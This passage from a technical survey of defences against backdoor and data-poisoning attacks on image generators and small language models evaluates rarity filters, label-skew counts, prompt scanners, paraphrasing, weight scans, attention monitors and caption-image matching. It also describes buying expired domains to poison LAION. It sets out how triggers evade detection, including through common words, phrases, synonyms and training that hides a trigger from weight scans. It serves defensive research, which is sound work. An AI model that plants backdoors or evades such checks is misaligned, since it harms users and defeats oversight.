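In one case examined in detail, a rare-word trigger in film reviews, ONION missed the trigger in 222 of 912 reviews, and the backdoor activated in all of them. Where ONION deleted the trigger, the attack worked 18 percent of the time.

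ONION also deleted at least one word from 29 percent of clean reviews, and most of the deleted words were rare. These deletions hardly matter for a classifier. In one example, ONION removed "screen" along with the trigger, and a review is still positive or negative without that word. But an image generator would probably leave out the screen if the word were deleted, so the one-point drop in accuracy doesn't show how much the deletions would harm generated images.

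A false-alarm rate of 29 percent would also make ONION nearly useless as an alarm. If one prompt in 10,000 contained a trigger, the software would flag about 2,900 prompts without triggers and have a three-in-four chance of flagging the one with a trigger.

Unusual words are even harder to detect in captions, because many captions are not sentences. Nearly every string is improbable in the power-tool caption that begins "Dynabrade 52632" and ends "(Replaces 50306 and 50346)", so "Varnook" would not stand out there the way "cf" does in a film review.

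### How many captions a rarity filter would flag

The simplest filter for training data needs no language model. It flags every caption with a word that occurs only once in the dataset. For LAION-2B-en, the count by Elazar and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many captions that would be. Suppose 1.8 percent of the words in captions occur only once, and a typical caption has 10 words. If each word's chance of being such a word does not depend on the other words in the caption, the share of captions with at least one is

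$$1 - (1 - 0.018)^{10} \approx 0.17.$$

That is about 17 percent, or some 385 million of the 2.32 billion captions.

The independence assumption is surely wrong. A caption with one part number often has another, and if rare strings cluster, they appear in fewer captions. The team also almost certainly counted distinct strings, which would make the 1.8 percent too high, because many distinct strings occur more than once. The 17 percent is therefore better treated as an upper bound for a caption of typical length. Longer captions raise the figure, but not past the overall limit of 24 percent. In large text collections, roughly half of the distinct words tend to occur only once. At half the rate, the filter would flag 9 percent of captions, still about 210 million.

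The larger problem is that the filter would miss the attack. A model needs many examples to learn a trigger, so if an attacker plants 250 captions with "varnook", the word occurs 250 times. To catch it, the filter would have to flag every word that occurs 250 times or fewer, which would flag many more harmless captions than flagging only words that occur once. Even if it flagged only 385 million captions, one in 1.5 million of them would be poisoned.

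A developer might accept these losses, given that LAION's similarity filter discarded about 90 percent of the candidate pairs. The developer could also delete the rare words and keep the captions. With a high enough cutoff, either policy would remove "varnook", but it would also remove the names of villages, minor artists and products, so the generator could no longer draw them on request. An attacker could respond by planting more captions to make the trigger less rare, or by choosing a common word.

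### Testing what each word does

A defender can also test whether a rare word has an unusual effect. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) did this for a poisoned classifier in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*. They inserted each word in the vocabulary into sample texts and measured how often the classifier switched to the attacker's label. They plotted this label flip rate against the word's frequency in a large collection of books. Most rare words have little effect, so a rare word that flips nearly every label stands out on the plot.

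The triggers stood out clearly for film reviews and offensive tweets. They stood out less for spam emails, where the attack was weaker and the team's main method flipped only about 58 percent of labels. The plot therefore exposes strong backdoors better than weak ones. Kurita and colleagues expected it to work less well on triggers made of several words.

Whether a trigger looks rare on a plot can also depend on the reference text. In another experiment, the team used the names of five technology companies as triggers, which flipped every label. A recent company's name may be very rare in books but common in news or on the web.

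*WeDef* (2022) compares its own defence with a simple rule based on the plot. The rule inserts each word into 100 clean samples and treats the word as a trigger if more than 90 percent of them change label. It does not use word frequency, and it requires a trained model and a clear definition of a changed output.

For an image generator, the equivalent is to add each word to 100 prompts and look for an unexpected object. Testing the 22,833 dictionary words in LAION-Aesthetic would take about 2.3 million images, which a large company could afford. Testing 555 million strings would take about 55 billion images, so the defender needs to shorten the list first.

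### Words that always come with the same label

Counting how often a word appears with each label can provide that shorter list. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, tested this on a small language model they had fine-tuned to judge film reviews. Their method has two stages.

The software first discards very common words such as "and". For every remaining word $w$, it estimates how much more often the word occurs in reviews with the suspected target label than in the others:

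$$\text{LLR}(w) = \ln \frac{P(w \mid \text{target label})}{P(w \mid \text{other labels})}$$

This is a log-likelihood ratio, so a word that is equally frequent under both labels scores zero. In the second stage, the software inserts the highest-scoring words, perhaps 100 of them, into reviews with the other label and checks whether the model changes its answer. Since the defender does not know the attacker's target, the software repeats the process for each possible label.

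In the main test, the attacker added the word "seriously" to 5 percent of the positive reviews and left their labels alone. Here are five of the ten words with the highest scores:

| Word | Uses in positive reviews | Uses in negative reviews | Score | Negative reviews that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seriously (trigger) | 185 | 11 | 2.71 | 91% |
| powerful | 36 | 0 | 2.34 | 54% |
| portrait | 35 | 2 | 2.31 | 1% |
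| solid | 33 | 0 | 2.25 | 40% |
| terrific | 26 | 2 | 2.01 | 47% |

A rarity filter would have missed "seriously", which occurs far more often than the other words in the table. The defence caught it because it appeared mostly in reviews with one label. The second stage was also needed, because words that aren't triggers can be just as skewed towards one label. "Portrait" appears almost only in positive reviews but flips almost no predictions. "Powerful" flips more than half, presumably because it is a real sign of a positive review.

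Raghuram and colleagues also tried "honestly" and "xylophone" as triggers. "Honestly" flipped 66 percent of the negative reviews in the training data and "xylophone" flipped 81 percent, so the 90 percent rule in *WeDef* would have caught "seriously" but missed these two.

The method did much worse against an attack with fewer poisoned examples. This time the attacker added "seriously" to negative reviews and changed their labels to positive, which teaches the model faster:

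| Poisoned share | Poisoned reviews | Attack success | Trigger's rank by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | about 7 | 41% | near the average word |
| 0.5% | about 17 | over 95% | 639th |
| 1% | about 34 | over 95% | 149th |

At 0.2 percent the count did not expose the trigger, but the backdoor was also weak. The middle row is more worrying, because the backdoor worked almost every time and a list of 100 candidates would have missed the trigger. Even at 1 percent, the defender would have needed a longer list. Raghuram and colleagues recommend a lower threshold for this kind of attack, so that more words go on to the second stage.

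The trigger's ordinary uses may have helped to hide it. If the 5 percent in the main test meant 181 reviews, as it did elsewhere in the paper, "seriously" occurred naturally about 4 times in positive reviews and 11 times in negative ones. Seven relabelled reviews would raise the positive count to 11, and the word would no longer be associated with either label.

An invented word would not have been hidden in this way, but seven uses might still have been too few to reveal it. The published scores imply that the software treats any count of three or less as about three. A word with seven positive uses and no negative ones would then score about 0.7, far below the tenth word on the list, which scored 1.9. Without some such adjustment, every word that occurred only once would look completely one-sided.

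### Words that always come with the same picture

The same idea should work better on captions than word frequency alone, because a backdoor depends on a link between a word and a kind of picture. Captions have no labels, so the defender would first have to group the images, for instance by the similarity of their CLIP vectors.

Suppose there are 10,000 groups of equal size. If a word has nothing to do with the pictures and occurs $k$ times, the probability that all its pictures fall into one group is

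$$\left(\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{k-1}.$$

For a word that occurs five times, the probability is one in $10^{16}$, so chance would produce practically no such word even among 555 million strings. If "varnook" occurred 300 times, always with a teapot, chance could not plausibly explain it.

A filter that flags words for appearing mostly with one kind of picture would also flag many legitimate words. "Omnispeed", for example, is the name of a shoe, so it presumably appears with shoes nearly every time. The filter would flag millions of brand names and model numbers, though it would pass rare words that appear with all sorts of pictures, such as common misspellings.

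The rest of the caption can help narrow the list. In "a varnook bicycle on a beach", every other word suggests a picture without a teapot, whereas the other words in a shoe caption usually suggest a shoe. A defender could look for words that predict the picture when the rest of the caption predicts something else. An attacker can avoid this by writing "varnook, blue teapot", but that may weaken the backdoor. The defender could also check whether all the captions come from a few new websites, then train a trial model and see whether "varnook" makes it produce teapots instead of bicycles.

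All of this requires both the training images and their captions, sensible groups, and enough poisoned pairs to form a pattern. If the images are sorted too finely, blue teapots may be split across several groups, which weakens the pattern. Sorting too coarsely puts them in with a lot of other kitchenware. Someone who downloads a finished model has no captions to count, so they can use only the second stage, without a shortlist.

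### Scanners for user prompts

A company that runs a generator can also check its users' prompts. Braun and colleagues, who planted backdoors in models that produce both text and pictures, tested four ready-made scanners on their triggers. For each type of trigger, they scanned 100 prompts containing it, along with 100 clean prompts.

Two of the scanners look for prompt injection, which is text meant to override a model's instructions, such as a request to ignore them. They flagged almost nothing because a trigger word contains no instructions. A third scanner looks for invisible characters. It flagged nothing because the Greek omicron that replaced each "o" is visible.

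The fourth scanner, a gibberish classifier, flagged 70 percent of the prompts with omicrons, 4 to 6 percent of the prompts with an inserted common word, and none of the clean ones. The 70 percent seems accidental, because the swapped letters make many words unreadable to the classifier and the prompt resembles noise. An otherwise normal prompt with a single "varnook" would look much less like noise, but the team did not test any rare words.

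The absence of false alarms on 100 clean prompts is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. All the prompts also came from the team's own tidy training set, whereas real users type misspellings, product names and long lists of artistic styles, which might cause false alarms.

A check that flags any word mixing Latin and Greek letters would detect look-alike letters better than any of the four scanners. This weakens Jiang and colleagues' argument for preferring such letters to rare words. Look-alike letters are harder for a person to see, but software can find them with a simple rule, and no such rule separates "varnook" from a brand name.

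### Rewording the prompt

A defence can also change every prompt, suspicious or not, in ways that may break a trigger. *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes software that replaces foreign look-alike characters with Latin letters, swaps some words for synonyms or translations, and then makes small random spelling changes. For example, "beautiful car" might become "beautful car".

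The defence cut attack success from about 100 percent to zero for four of the six triggers tested, and to about 30 percent for the other two. Image quality was measured by FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. It improved slightly, so the defence seemed to have no drawbacks.

Largely the same researchers reached a different conclusion a year later. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *PEPPER*, had a language model rewrite each prompt so that the words were distant in meaning but the picture would look similar. "Latte" might become "beige beverage". The language model also added harmless details to make the prompt longer. They compared this with simpler kinds of rewording, using a backdoor whose trigger was a meaningless two-letter string followed by "pen":

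| Defence | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.1 |
| Ordinary paraphrase | 99% | 11.2 |
| Synonyms wherever possible | 100% | 48.6 |
| The 2024 method | 32% | 85.1 |
| PEPPER | 0% | 38.0 |

(GPT-4o judged whether each attack succeeded. By a CLIP test, the 2024 method left 63 percent.)

The 2024 method now had by far the worst image quality. The team blames the random spelling changes, which can turn "pen" into "pan" or "cat" into "car". Such a change does more damage in a short prompt than in the long face descriptions the 2024 study used to measure quality. This may explain most of the disagreement.

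Synonyms and paraphrases did not help at all. The PEPPER team says this is because a backdoor also affects words close to the trigger in the text encoder's vector space. In one of their examples, "pretty neko" ("neko" is Japanese for cat) still set off a backdoor whose trigger was "beautiful cat". The reason may be simpler for the trigger with "pen". A meaningless string has no synonyms, so the software probably left it unchanged. "Varnook" would survive in the same way.

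PEPPER's own results depended on the trigger. One of the attacks, which alters the denoiser, used three triggers. On short prompts, PEPPER reduced the attack's success rate to zero for the rare string "sks" and to about 10 percent for another artificial identifier, but left it at 100 percent for "latte coffee". Rare strings were therefore easier to defend against, at least for this attack. The printed examples suggest why. When asked to rewrite "a bath room sink with large mirror" followed by the artificial identifier, the language model described the sink and mirror but dropped the identifier. It could describe coffee, and did, so the new prompt still produced the attacker's picture.

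Longer prompts weakened many of the attacks even without a defence. The team attributes this to the generator dividing its attention among all the tokens in the prompt. If $M$ tokens share it equally, the trigger gets $1/M$, so extra words dilute it. For the trigger with "pen", success fell from 100 percent on short prompts to about 1 percent on captions from COCO, a standard set of image descriptions. "Latte coffee" still worked at least 97 percent of the time, so the equal-shares assumption cannot hold for every backdoor. PEPPER reduced that success rate only to between 73 and 81 percent.

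On these longer captions, PEPPER raised the average FID from about 25 to 34. The team attributes this to small differences in style, but FID compares whole sets of images and does not measure whether each picture shows what the user asked for. Some of the printed rewrites change much more than style. "A photo of beautiful car" became a picture of a "metallic chariot", and a prompt about a person lying on a bed became a workstation with a cat nearby. "A photo of sks" became a collection of rifles with ammunition boxes, no doubt because an SKS is a rifle.

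Losing rare strings also hurts honest users, because someone who wants a picture of a particular shoe, village or comic-book character needs the name to reach the generator. Services that already use a language model to expand users' prompts may get some protection as a side effect, but the paraphrase result suggests that ordinary rewording is not enough.

### Triggers that rarity does not reveal

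An attacker can avoid every rarity filter by using a common word as the trigger. In Braun and colleagues' experiments, common words such as "cool" worked about as well as the look-alike letter, and the gibberish scanner flagged at most 6 percent of them. ONION can still catch a common word that an attacker inserts at random, but Braun and colleagues placed theirs where an adjective would naturally go. Raghuram and colleagues warn that methods like ONION may fail when the trigger is a harmless, grammatical phrase.

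Word combinations are even harder to detect. "Latte coffee" consists of two ordinary words, and only the pair is unusual. A defender could count pairs, as Raghuram and colleagues suggest, but unusual pairs are common. The 22,833 dictionary words in LAION-Aesthetic can form about 521 million ordered pairs, and a harmless caption may well contain one that appears in no other caption.

Testing words one at a time can also miss a trigger that is a phrase. When Raghuram and colleagues planted the phrase "tell me seriously", the full phrase worked on 99 percent of reviews from the dataset used for training, but "seriously" alone worked on only 21 percent, so a scan of single words would probably have flagged none of the three.

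Some attacks use a grammatical template as the trigger instead of a word. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes one against text classifiers, in which the attacker rephrases ordinary sentences to fit the template. Every word in these sentences can be common, so rewording them is a more natural defence than counting word frequencies. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) reports that earlier researchers removed a considerable number of these triggers by translating the text into another language and back. Sentence structure may be less practical as a trigger for image generators, since many captions and prompts are lists or fragments.

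A backdoor can also respond to a meaning that many words express. Raghuram and colleagues trained a model to respond to "Give your honest opinion." On film reviews, it reacted almost as reliably when they replaced "honest" with "truthful" or "sincere", with success rates above 99 percent on one dataset and around 96 percent on another. An attacker could therefore divide the poisoned examples among several synonyms, so that no single word is frequent enough or skewed enough toward one label to attract attention. For a different phrase, however, one of three synonyms hardly worked.

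Finally, poisoning may not need a trigger. Nightshade corrupts the meaning of everyday words, so its captions can contain only normal words. Braun and colleagues also cite a 2025 attack called silent branding, in which the training pictures contain a small logo. A generator trained on them adds the logo to its own pictures, whatever the prompt. Searching the captions would not reveal this attack, because the tampering is in the images.

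## Tests of defences that inspect the model or the image

A filter that looks for unusual words misses a backdoor triggered by "cool" or "latte coffee". But the trigger still has to change the model's internal response and the image it produces, and defenders can look for either effect regardless of how rare the word is. Their options depend on whether they have the model's weights, a running model, a finished image or a set of training pairs.

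### Ranking every token by its effect on an add-on

People who customise an image generator often share only their weight changes, in a small file called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A user adds this file to a standard generator, for instance to teach it a drawing style. According to *TokenScanner*, a September 2026 paper, the hosting platform Hugging Face examined 10,000 image-generation models in June 2026, and more than 70 percent were LoRAs. The paper introduces a scanner that searches a LoRA for a trigger without running any prompts that contain the trigger.

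Suppose that "varnook" is a single token and appears in many of an add-on's training captions. Inside the generator, a weight matrix multiplies the token's vector. Each training example $i$ changes that matrix slightly, in proportion to a correction $\delta_i$ and to the vector itself. The vector is nearly the same every time, so the changes add up to

$$\Delta W \approx -\eta \left(\sum_i \delta_i\right) \bar{h}_t^\top$$

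where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{h}_t$ is the part of the trigger's vector that stays the same from caption to caption. If the finished add-on then receives any token $w$ with vector $h(w)$, its response is

$$\Delta W\, h(w) \approx -\eta \left(\sum_i \delta_i\right) \left(\bar{h}_t^\top h(w)\right).$$

The last bracket is a single number measuring how well the token's vector lines up with the trigger's, so the trigger should get an unusually large response, its close neighbours a smaller one, and unrelated tokens very little. The word's frequency in the add-on's own training captions matters, but its frequency on the web does not enter the formula. In the team's tests, the trigger generally rose in the ranking as its share of those captions increased.

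A harmless add-on can also react strongly to a word, because its maker may have chosen one to activate the new style. The scanner compares each add-on with harmless ones. It puts every token in the vocabulary into four short templates, such as "a photo of" followed by the token, and ranks the responses. It then divides the sum of the five highest scores by the sum of the 20 highest. The result is 0.25 if all 20 are equal and approaches 1 if a few tokens dominate. The scanner treats an add-on as suspicious if its result would place it in the top tenth of the harmless ones. For changes to the text encoder, the scanner uses the largest shift in any token's vector instead. The scan takes under four seconds, not counting loading time, and generates no images.

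The team tested 840 backdoored add-ons and 840 popular public ones that they treated as harmless. The scanner detected 96.55 percent of the backdoored add-ons and raised false alarms on 10.95 percent of the others:

| Attack | Type of trigger | Add-ons | Detected | Trigger token in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MasqLoRA | Adjectives | 240 | 100% | 99.6% |
| PoisonLoRA | Common keywords | 120 | 95.8% | 98.3% |
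| PoisonLoRA | Secret keywords | 120 | 100% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | Text at the end of the prompt | 120 | 80.0% | 98.3% |
| Rickrolling | Look-alike characters | 240 | 100% | 100% |

Across all the attacks, a trigger token was among the top five candidates 99.4 percent of the time. When a trigger had several tokens, finding any one of them counted as a success, so "nook" would have counted for "varnook".

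Common keywords were almost as easy to find as secret ones. Two older methods flagged only 2 and 3 percent of the add-ons with common keywords, even though the team gave the methods prompts that contained the trigger.

An unusual trigger can even be harder to detect. On two newer generators, detection was perfect for three of the four triggers tested. The fourth, a password-like string of letters and digits, raised the scores of more than 900 neighbouring tokens, so the top five no longer stood out from the top 20. Detection recovered when the team enlarged the top group from five tokens to 1,000, but an auditor would not know in advance to make that change.

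The scanner needs the add-on's weights, the original generator and a set of harmless add-ons for comparison. The team tested the full-vocabulary scan only on add-ons. For a complete model, a defender can subtract the original weights and examine the difference, but a model trained from scratch on poisoned web captions has no clean original to subtract. The team used subtraction in a related test that scores one prompt at a time. Across 15 attack settings, that test caught 95.9 percent of triggered prompts and falsely flagged 3.65 percent of clean ones.

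Neither version was tested on Hydra. The full scan might work poorly on it, because if a model has 50 or more triggers, trigger tokens with about equal scores could fill the top 20 places. The ratio would then be close to 0.25, which looks harmless.

### How many alarms would be true

A false-alarm rate of 11 percent is a serious problem if backdoors are rare. Assume that one add-on in 1,000 has one. The share of alarms that are true is then

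$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.9655}{0.001 \times 0.9655 + 0.999 \times 0.1095} \approx 0.009,$$

or about 0.9 percent. In a library of 100,000 add-ons, the scanner would flag 97 of the 100 backdoored ones along with about 10,900 harmless ones.

In the team's tests, a stricter threshold cut false alarms to 5.24 percent but also cut detections to 84.29 percent. Only about 1.6 percent of alarms would then be true, and the scanner would miss 16 of the 100 backdoors instead of three. The proportion of true alarms depends mostly on the assumed share of backdoored add-ons. If one in ten add-ons were backdoored, about half of the alarms at the original threshold would be true.

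The scan is still useful as a first step. If the attacks resemble those in the test, an add-on that passes has roughly a one-in-26,000 chance of containing a backdoor, compared with one in 1,000 before the scan. When the scan flags an add-on, it also gives a short list of tokens to test. Testing the top five with 20 images each requires 100 images, whereas testing every dictionary word from LAION-Aesthetic on a single model would require over two million.

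That follow-up works only if the prompts can produce the backdoor's effect. If the trigger "varnook" only turns bicycles into teapots, the prompt "a photo of varnook" would probably show nothing unusual, so the auditor would also have to guess that the prompt must mention a bicycle.

### Reading triggers from a language model's weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tried a similar approach on small language models. The models answered questions about capital cities correctly, but after a two-word trigger phrase they agreed with any wrong answer the user suggested. Khilar also trained them to answer honestly after decoy phrases that shared a word with the trigger, so that finding an unusual phrase would not be enough to identify the trigger.

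The method subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token. Used directly, this ranking is almost worthless, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same directions in a model whatever it learns. Even two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measured what was normal for each token in a handful of clean fine-tunes:

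$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

Here $\sigma(k)$ is the suspect model's response to token $k$, and $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation of that response in comparisons between clean models. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models, one of which had a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, the top-ranked word or word fragment was part of the trigger. The test did not require running the suspect model, which matters to an auditor who does not trust it.

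An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar built backdoors whose training also penalised a strong response to the trigger. The backdoors still worked every time, but the method identified the wrong token in all eight models. The trigger ranked first in at least one part of each model, so a longer list of candidates would have included it, though probably with more false alarms. TokenScanner measures a similar quantity and may have the same weakness, but its team did not test it against an attacker who trains a model to evade it.

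Khilar's results come from one artificial task and models of at most half a billion parameters, far smaller than current systems. Khilar also notes that the method works least well on triggers made of common tokens, so TokenScanner's success with common keywords may not carry over to language models. Khilar cites cryptographic work showing that an attacker who can freely construct a model's weights can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection. Backdoors learned from poisoned training examples may be easier to find.

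### Monitoring attention and activations

A company that runs a generator can monitor the model's internal activity as it processes each prompt. This monitoring detects a backdoor only when someone types the trigger, so it is more useful for protecting a running service than for auditing a model before release.

*T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) detects triggers using cross-attention maps, which show where each token influences the picture. (Despite the shared surnames, this is not the team that built Hydra.) With "a bicycle on a beach", the map for "bicycle" should cover the bicycle and the map for "beach" the background. When a trigger is present, the other words' maps tend to take on the trigger's pattern. The simpler version of T2IShield flags a prompt if its maps are too similar to one another. Another version compares how the maps vary together, using a classifier trained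 on prompts with and without triggers.

On two attacks, T2IShield reached an F1 score of 88.9 percent. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of alarms that are true, with recall $R$, the share of triggered prompts that raise an alarm:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Much of the same team found that the pattern was weaker or absent in newer attacks. In *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead examined how attention changes over the 50 denoising steps. The text encoder adds a marker to the end of each prompt, and the marker's vector summarises the whole text. Attention to this marker changed faster than average attention to the other tokens when the prompt was ordinary, and more slowly when it contained a trigger. Their method, DAA, averaged an F1 of 79.5 percent across five attacks, compared with 41.5 percent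 for the best earlier method.

NaviT2I, the defence in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* by Zhai, Li and colleagues, masks one word of the prompt at a time and measures how much the generator's internal activations change at the first denoising step. It divides that change by the distance the prompt's text vectors move, so a word stands out when its effect is large relative to the change in the prompt's meaning. The method skips very common words such as "the", which makes it faster but could cause it to miss a trigger made only of such words. Checking a typical caption takes about seven denoising steps, compared with 50 to generate a picture. The method works less well on triggers that are whole sentences, probably because no single word has much effect.

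Two methods from 2026 start from normal behaviour instead of a known sign of a backdoor. In *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) made attention artificially weaker or stronger and recorded how the generator responded. Their software, SET, learns the normal range of responses from 1,000 clean prompts and flags anything outside it. They compared it with the older methods on five attacks, including EvilEdit, whose trigger was "beautiful cat", and IBA, which uses sentence structure as the trigger and needs no odd word:

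| Method | EvilEdit | IBA | Average of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield (classifier version) | 45.0% | 5.5% | 69.3% |
| DAA (stronger version) | 76.6% | 78.3% | 86.0% |
| NaviT2I | 70.8% | 54.9% | 85.0% |
| SET | 83.4% | 92.9% | 95.1% |

These percentages are AUC scores, the probability that a method rates a random triggered prompt as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50 percent. T2IShield's 5.5 percent on IBA means it nearly always rated triggered prompts as less suspicious than clean ones. Despite its good score, SET classified only 64.9 percent of the IBA test prompts correctly with its learned threshold.

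The other 2026 method, NDDL, predicts each denoising step from the one before. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, trained the predictor on measurements of attention, the unfinished image and the estimated noise, all taken from clean prompts. NDDL treats a prompt as suspicious when the prediction error is large. To find the trigger, it tries several bland substitutes for each word and checks whether the error falls. NDDL classified between 96.8 and 99 percent of prompts correctly across five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5. It identified a one-token trigger in 98.8 percent of cases and every token of a sentence trigger in 89.2 percent.

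The published scores are a poor basis for ranking these methods. NaviT2I, SET and NDDL each had the best average in the paper that introduced it, and results for the same method vary between papers. NaviT2I's accuracy on EvilEdit is 71.7 percent in its own paper, 61.2 percent in SET's and 94.8 percent in NDDL's. The three teams used different prompts, and NDDL's team also used a different version of the generator for its main tests. The teams may also have planted the backdoor differently.

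In another comparison, *TokenScanner* set every method's threshold from the same 1,000 clean prompts. NaviT2I caught 68 percent of triggered prompts on average, SET 52 percent, and the two versions of DAA 11 and 18 percent. TokenScanner's own prompt test did much better than all of them.

### Hydra against T2IShield and DAA

Hydra's triggers are rare words, so its results show whether rare triggers leave obvious traces inside a model. Wang and colleagues ran T2IShield and DAA on prompts that contained Hydra's triggers and reported these F1 scores:

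| Method | LAION prompts | COCO prompts | ImageNet prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, simple | 8.2% | 9.3% | 15.5% |
| T2IShield, classifier | 16.6% | 21.9% | 32.1% |
| DAA, simple | 30.8% | 31.5% | 66.2% |
| DAA, stronger | 20.4% | 21.9% | 46.4% |

Even the best of these results is poor. If half of the test prompts contained a trigger, as is usual in such tests, a program that flagged every prompt would have 50 percent precision, 100 percent recall and an F1 score of 66.7 percent.

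The team that developed the attack also ran the test, using the defences' default thresholds. Those thresholds were set using other attacks and may not suit Hydra's models. The team did not report AUC scores, which would have shown whether a better threshold could have helped. It also did not test NaviT2I, SET or NDDL.

Hydra's design gives some reason to expect low scores, though. T2IShield relies on the trigger overwhelming the rest of the prompt. A Hydra trigger swaps one object and leaves the background unchanged, so the other words can keep fairly normal attention maps. T2IShield performed poorly against other object-swapping attacks, apparently for the same reason.

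### Comparing the picture with the prompt

Someone using a generator through a website can check whether an image matches its prompt without seeing the model's attention maps, for example by noticing that a request for a bicycle produced a teapot. *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) automates this check.

For "a varnook bicycle on a beach", a language model lists the objects in the prompt. A vision-language model lists the objects in the picture several times, and only those named in at least half of its answers are kept. The beach is in both lists, the bicycle is only in the first, and the teapot is only in the second. This mismatch alone proves little, since generators often add or omit objects by mistake. Such mistakes tend to disappear when the prompt changes, but a planted object stays. The software therefore removes the beach from the prompt, generates new pictures (five by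 default) and checks whether each still contains a teapot.

The second stage cut BlackMirror's false alarms from 93 percent of clean prompts to 15 percent. BlackMirror caught an average of 95 percent of triggered prompts across attacks that replaced objects, added patches, changed styles or produced a fixed picture. The procedure does not depend on how common the trigger word is, so it can be used for both "varnook" and "cool".

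A 15 percent false-alarm rate would still be too high for a filter that blocks pictures automatically, because a service with a million clean requests a day would block 150,000 of them. The extra pictures also add a lot of computation to each check, so the method seems better suited to investigating a suspicious result than to screening every request. It also cannot detect a planted change that matches the prompt. For example, a backdoor that puts a blue teapot into pictures would go unnoticed whenever the user had asked for one.

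### Matching captions to images before training

A developer can make a similar comparison between each image and its caption before training. LAION's CLIP filter does this by giving each pair a single similarity score.

A filter that compares the vectors of a caption and its picture should give a low score to a picture of a teapot captioned "a varnook bicycle on a beach", because "bicycle" and "beach" move the caption's vector away from the picture's. Replacing the trigger "varnook" with a common word such as "cool" hardly changes the score. The filter can therefore remove the pair whether its trigger is rare or common, whereas a rarity filter would miss the common one.

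Before building BlackMirror, Li and colleagues tried plain CLIP similarity between prompts and generated pictures. This method separated triggered from clean prompts well when the backdoor replaced the whole picture, but poorly when the backdoor changed one object, added a patch or altered the style. For patches, the method flagged 44 percent of triggered prompts and 50 percent of clean ones, which is no better than guessing. The test used generated pictures, not training pairs, so it did not measure how much poison a data filter would remove. But a filter would probably have the same difficulty with a beach photograph that has a small patch in one corner and an otherwise accurate caption.

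A finer check could list the objects in each caption and image, as BlackMirror does, and look for objects that appear in only one of them. It would find many mismatches in web data, because shop captions often name a brand and leave out what is in the picture, and a news caption may describe an event that the photograph does not show. BlackMirror can generate more pictures to check whether a mismatch is accidental, but a training pair has only one image. The developer would have to look for the same mismatch in other pairs, such as several captions with "varnook" that all mention something other than the teapot in the picture.

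Poisoned examples are harder to filter out when their captions are accurate. A filter that checks whether captions match images has no basis for rejecting a picture of a blue teapot captioned "varnook, blue teapot". Nightshade's altered images are difficult for a similar reason, since each still looks to a person like the object in its caption. Whether CLIP would detect the alteration depends on whether it affects CLIP as well as the generator.

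The two kinds of filter therefore catch different pairs. A rarity filter could flag a picture of a blue teapot captioned "varnook, blue teapot" but would pass a picture of a teapot captioned "a cool bicycle on a beach". A matching filter should do the opposite. Both would pass a picture of a blue teapot captioned "cool blue teapot", but that pair is weak poison because "cool" appears in many clean captions that have nothing to do with teapots.

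## What has been observed in real datasets and shared models

In the experiments described so far, researchers planted every backdoor themselves, in models they controlled. There appears to be no confirmed case of anyone planting a rare-word trigger in a public caption dataset or a released image generator. But public datasets have been open to tampering, and at least one trigger seems to have got into public data by accident.

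### Expired links

Whoever owns a web address on LAION's list decides what picture later downloaders receive. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how many of those addresses a stranger could buy. They looked up every domain in ten datasets from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022. A domain counted as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar also had it for sale. Here are five of the datasets, with the last column converted from percentages:

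| Dataset | Pairs | Share on expired domains | Images a buyer could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 232,000 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 747,000 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 204,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 14,400 |
| CC-3M | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 2,600 |

For $60, somebody could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. People were still downloading such datasets. Researchers bought six domains from each dataset, answered every image request with an error message, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

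The buyer of an expired domain can replace its images but not their captions, which may not be a serious obstacle to a rare-word attack. If a shop has gone out of business, its old domain may host nearly every picture whose caption contains its brand name, and a buyer could replace them all at once. Carlini and colleagues tested a different attack. They replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, left the captions unchanged, and trained a CLIP model on the result. The model misclassified a chosen image as planned 60 percent of the time. Their attack used no trigger word and targeted image recognition, so it is only indirect evidence about image generators.

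The team also checked whether anyone had already done this by looking for domains whose images and owner had both changed since the dataset's release. In CC-3M, one domain with more than ten images met both conditions. A domain squatter had bought it and was returning an advertisement for every image request. In LAION-400M, about 183 million images had changed by August 2022. The team examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious.

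This search could have missed an attack on a domain with only a few images. It also could not detect a page whose poisoned pictures and alt text were published before the crawl, because neither the pictures nor the owner would change afterwards.

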